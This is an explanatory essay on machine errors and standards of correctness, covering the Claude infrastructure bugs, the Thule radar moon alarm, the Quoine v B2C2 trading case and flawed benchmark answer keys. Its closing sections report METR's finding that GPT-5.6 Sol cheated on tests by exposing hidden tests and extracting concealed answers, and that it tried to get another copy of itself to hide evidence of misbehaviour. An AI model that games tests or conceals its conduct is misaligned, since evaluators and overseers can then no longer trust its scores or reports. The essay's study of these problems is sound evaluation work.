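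This case is the closest any language model in this report comes to an error of functioning. It doesn't quite fit Turing's definition, because he had mechanical and electrical faults in mind and these chips apparently worked. Fresco and Primiero would call a compiler's mistranslation an error of design. But the model's weights were unchanged, and the service didn't behave as its engineers had designed it to.

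Anthropic also had an unusually clear standard for error. It runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and a reader's notes on the report, also titled *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, mention "strict equivalence standards" between them. If the same model gives worse answers on one kind of chip than on another, something is wrong, even if nobody knows the ideal answer.

Users began to complain in early August. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem first looked like normal variation in performance. That was a reasonable first guess, since a language model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. The routing bug affected 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, in its worst hour, according to Briefly's copy of the InfoQ article. Even then, most users would have noticed nothing, and those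 who did could not tell a misrouted request from an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic was better placed to tell, because it could have sent the same questions repeatedly to each kind of hardware and compared the results. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems went unnoticed internally for too long.

Willison's *Anthropic* quotes Anthropic's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. The denial matters to whether the answers were errors. If a company deliberately served worse answers at busy times, they would be correct by the company's intention and fall short only of what its customers wanted. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that it does not do this, although it published far more detail than it had to.

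### The moon as a missile attack

The Pentium and Claude failed because engineers had built or configured something wrongly. On 5 October 1960, a radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States even though its equipment worked. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar's pulses. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* says that the radars met every specification and "worked too well". Bomber crews waited for orders while the command in Colorado Springs spent 15 to 20 minutes trying to verify the warning.

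A simplified radar example shows how working equipment can produce such a report. Suppose a radar sends a pulse every 0.04 seconds and measures distance by treating each echo as a reflection of the latest pulse. This works for missiles, because an echo from anything within 6,000 kilometres returns before the next pulse leaves. The moon is about 385,000 kilometres away, so its echo takes about 2.57 seconds. By then the radar has sent 64 more pulses. It matches the echo to the last of these, sent 0.01 seconds earlier, and calculates a distance of 1,500 kilometres. The radar follows its program at every step, but the program relies on the false assumption that anything reflecting the pulses must be nearby.

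The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this alarm. Some computer scientists at the time hoped to prove mathematically that large programs were correct. Smith argued that such a proof compares two descriptions, the program and its specification. Both rest on what he called the model, the designers' earlier decisions about what kinds of things exist in the part of the world they care about and which of their properties matter. Proving that the program agrees with the specification doesn't show that the model fits the world, and the computer acts on the world, where things happen that the model left out.

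On this argument, the warning was false even though it was correct according to the specification. Adding the moon to the model would fix one omission, but the new model would still leave things out, because a model must do so to be usable.

Smith is right about what a proof covers, but the Pentium shows that proofs are still valuable. Division has an exact mathematical definition, which an unforeseen event like the moonrise can't make wrong. Trying to prove that the chip's table implemented that definition would have exposed the missing entries before Intel sold any chips. Designers also can't use Smith's argument to identify which omissions are dangerous, since it applies equally to harmless and lethal programs.

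The designers could have known that the moon reflects radar signals, because the US Army had bounced some off it in 1946, 14 years before the false warning. But somebody had to connect that fact with a system for detecting missiles. The people who judged the warning false used information the system didn't have. In Smith's account, they considered that international tension was fairly low, that the system was new, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

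### Trading programs at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, considered trades that programs had made without human intervention while their owners were asleep.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program to match. The program lost its price data and stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The setting that should have produced an alert was switched off.

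Over the next six days, the existing offers dwindled. On 19 April, Quoine's risk software used the few that remained to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. It flagged them as possibly unable to repay and bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program had sell orders at about 10 bitcoin for each ether, when the going rate was about 0.04.

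B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the going rate, the ether would have fetched about 12 bitcoin. One of the buyers owned only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no check for insufficient funds and spent about 3,000 in the buyer's name.

B2C2 had chosen its price deliberately. Its program calculated offers from those of other traders, so it couldn't run if there were none. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote almost all of the program, had therefore given it a fallback price. He first chose a very high number, then reduced it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10.

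| Program | What it did | Did it follow its code? | What people had got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoine's price program | Stopped making offers | Yes, without price data | Staff forgot to update it |
| Quoine's risk software | Bought ether at any price | Yes | Designers left out checks for abnormal prices and missing funds |
| B2C2's trading program | Asked for 10 bitcoin | Yes | Nothing, according to the majority of the judges |

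Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. Its own terms said that a filled order was irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

### Whose knowledge the court examined

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake, so the contracts did not bind them. Singapore law offers two ways out of a contract when one side was mistaken. Under the common law, the contract is void if the mistake was about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible body of rules, a court can set the contract aside if the other side ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

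Four of the five judges rejected the defence, for two reasons. The first was that the customers had been mistaken about the circumstances of the trades rather than the terms of the contract. The court relied on an English case of 1871 about a man who bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer is bound even if the seller notices the false belief, unless the seller knows that the buyer thinks the contract itself promises old oats. In the judges' view, Quoine's customers had made the same kind of mistake. The programs had priced the trades exactly as their owners had set them up to do, but the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't break down.

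The second reason concerned knowledge. Neither side knew about the trades until they were over, and the programs had no knowledge. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could do only what its programmer had written it to do, so they examined what Boonen knew. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that.

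The appeal judges concluded that Boonen hadn't known of the mistake in advance, and wrote that he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to do so. The trial judge had accepted that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how they might come about. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

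Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had already objected to the trial judge's similar approach. They argued that a programmer can't know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet, so the law of mistake could never be used against anyone who traded by program. The court replied that the programmer need only have had that kind of mistake in mind. It also extended the period in which the programmer's knowledge counts, to the moment of the contract. If Boonen had learned of the fault on 18 April and left his program running to profit from it, the court would have taken that into account.

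### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term and that the common law couldn't help them, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened, and considered the answer obvious. At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen had sent Quoine an email reporting a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

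Mance thought the majority's question was artificial because it made the trades depend on what a programmer had thought when writing the code, long before the market fault. Traders use computers as "outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and shouldn't have to accept whatever a machine does after an obvious breakdown. He pointed out that the link to outside prices might have failed because a mouse ate through a cable, in which case nobody at Quoine would have been at fault. Reversing the trades would not have harmed any third party's rights. If B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer, a court applying equity could have let that sale stand.

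The majority answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards. They also argued that both sides had chosen to trade without seeing the terms first, and could have bargained for a right to review unusual trades but hadn't. Mance accepted that contracts could deal with such problems, but said the same was true of most situations where courts had developed rules on mistake and misrepresentation.

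The majority's rule is more predictable. A firm can keep its profits if its programmer had honest reasons for the code, without having to guess whether a judge will later find the price too good. Mance's rule gives a more sensible result in this case, but it is harder to apply when the price is less extreme. If B2C2 had sold at 1.5 times the market price, reasonable traders might have disagreed about whether anything had gone wrong.

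The majority's rule would also be harder to apply to trained systems than Mance's, because it depends on a programmer who wrote the line that set the price and can explain why. If a language model set a price of 10 bitcoin, nobody would have written such a line, and its developers might never have thought about ether. Mance could still ask what a reasonable trader would make of the result. The decision therefore settles little about trained systems. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own, and the majority accepted that legislators might one day want to redesign the rules for algorithmic trading.

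### When the answer key is wrong

The judges had to choose a standard in court, but AI developers normally choose theirs in advance, as a test with an answer key. Two audits in 2026 found that the answer key itself was often wrong.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems taken from real projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code to fix the bug, and hidden tests determine whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

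The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required the solution to be written in one particular way. In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but gave the function another name would fail. Another 18.8% of the problems had tests for things the problem description didn't ask for. One set of tests covered three separate bugs in a piece of mathematical software, although the description mentioned only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

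The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which a strong model kept failing. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest programmer could pass those, a perfect one would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which people had taken as a sign that progress was slowing. On these figures, models were close to the highest score that good programming could earn.

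GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. All the models that OpenAI examined for such recall, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training. Passing these flawed tests therefore showed that a model remembered the solution, not that it broke its instructions, as a pass on ImpossibleBench does.

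OpenAI had looked for such flaws when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts independently checked every problem in order to remove bad ones. The flaws became easier to find as models improved. If a model scores 50%, the 82 bad problems can account for at most a third of its failures, and lack of skill is a good explanation for the rest. If it scores 80.9%, they could account for up to 86% of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" as well.

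Epoch AI had a similar problem with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics questions that experts wrote and vetted. A typical question takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June update dealt with errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

When a question's answer key was wrong, a model that solved the question correctly scored nothing. The test counted its answer as an error, although the mathematical error was in the key. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly unchanged, as one would expect if the bad questions had lowered all the models' scores about equally. The faulty keys therefore did not badly mislead people who used the test to compare models, but they did lead people to underestimate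 how much mathematics the models could do.

Epoch AI found the errors with help from AI systems, according to Tech Jack Solutions. When a model's answer differs from the answer key, a mathematician can read the model's argument and see which is right, which takes much less time than solving the problem from scratch. But this method won't find questions where the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

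### Three scores for one model

Even with a sound answer key, evaluators must decide how to score a right answer that a model got by cheating. METR (2026) faced this question when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to estimate the model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid code in its preliminary submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

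Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is below the 50% line (30%) if the tester counts the four cheating attempts as failures, at the line if the tester excludes them, and above it (70%) if the tester counts them as successes.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
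| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure | 3 out of 10 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 3 out of 6 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 7 out of 10 | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which measures how long a task someone can give the model and expect an acceptable result. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat. Counting cheating as success measures only how well the model satisfies the scoring program, which is the written objective. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

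METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Even the lowest depends on how many cheating attempts METR detected, since any it missed counted as honest successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic. METR judged, based partly on other test results and the long-term trend, that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing ones.

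As in METR's 2025 tests, the cheating is hard to explain by ignorance, although METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

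### Hindsight and the cases nobody reports

It is fairer to judge designers by whether they could have run a check that would have found the problem without their knowing what to look for than by how obvious the problem seems in hindsight. In all three cases, such a check was possible. The moon set off the radar's alarm, and it would have risen several times if the radar had run for a month before anyone connected it to the warning system. Intel could have tested numbers near the boundaries of its table, and Quoine could have left its alert switched on.

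This criticism is weaker against SWE-bench Verified, where three reviewers per problem ran a check of this kind and still missed the flaws, so the fact that a check was available doesn't prove it would have worked.

Whether hindsight is fair can also depend on what it is used for. Boonen's email is poor evidence of what he knew when he wrote his program, and the majority in *Quoine* were right not to blame him because of it. Mance, however, mostly used the email to decide whether B2C2 should keep the money. People who have to repair the effects of an error should use everything they have learned since.

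The cases in this section are also unrepresentative, because they all involve errors that somebody noticed. A wrong quotient, a missile attack that never arrives or a price 250 times too high is easy to recognise. Where the standard is vaguer or the right answer is unknown, an error can go unreported indefinitely, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often machines go wrong or which kind of error is most common. Accounts of even well-known cases can change years later, as the Pentium's did when Shirriff examined the chip.

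METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have detected something worse. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models appear to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in reported cases could then mean that behavior had either improved or worsened, and finding out which would require much deeper access to developers' internal systems than outside testers normally get.
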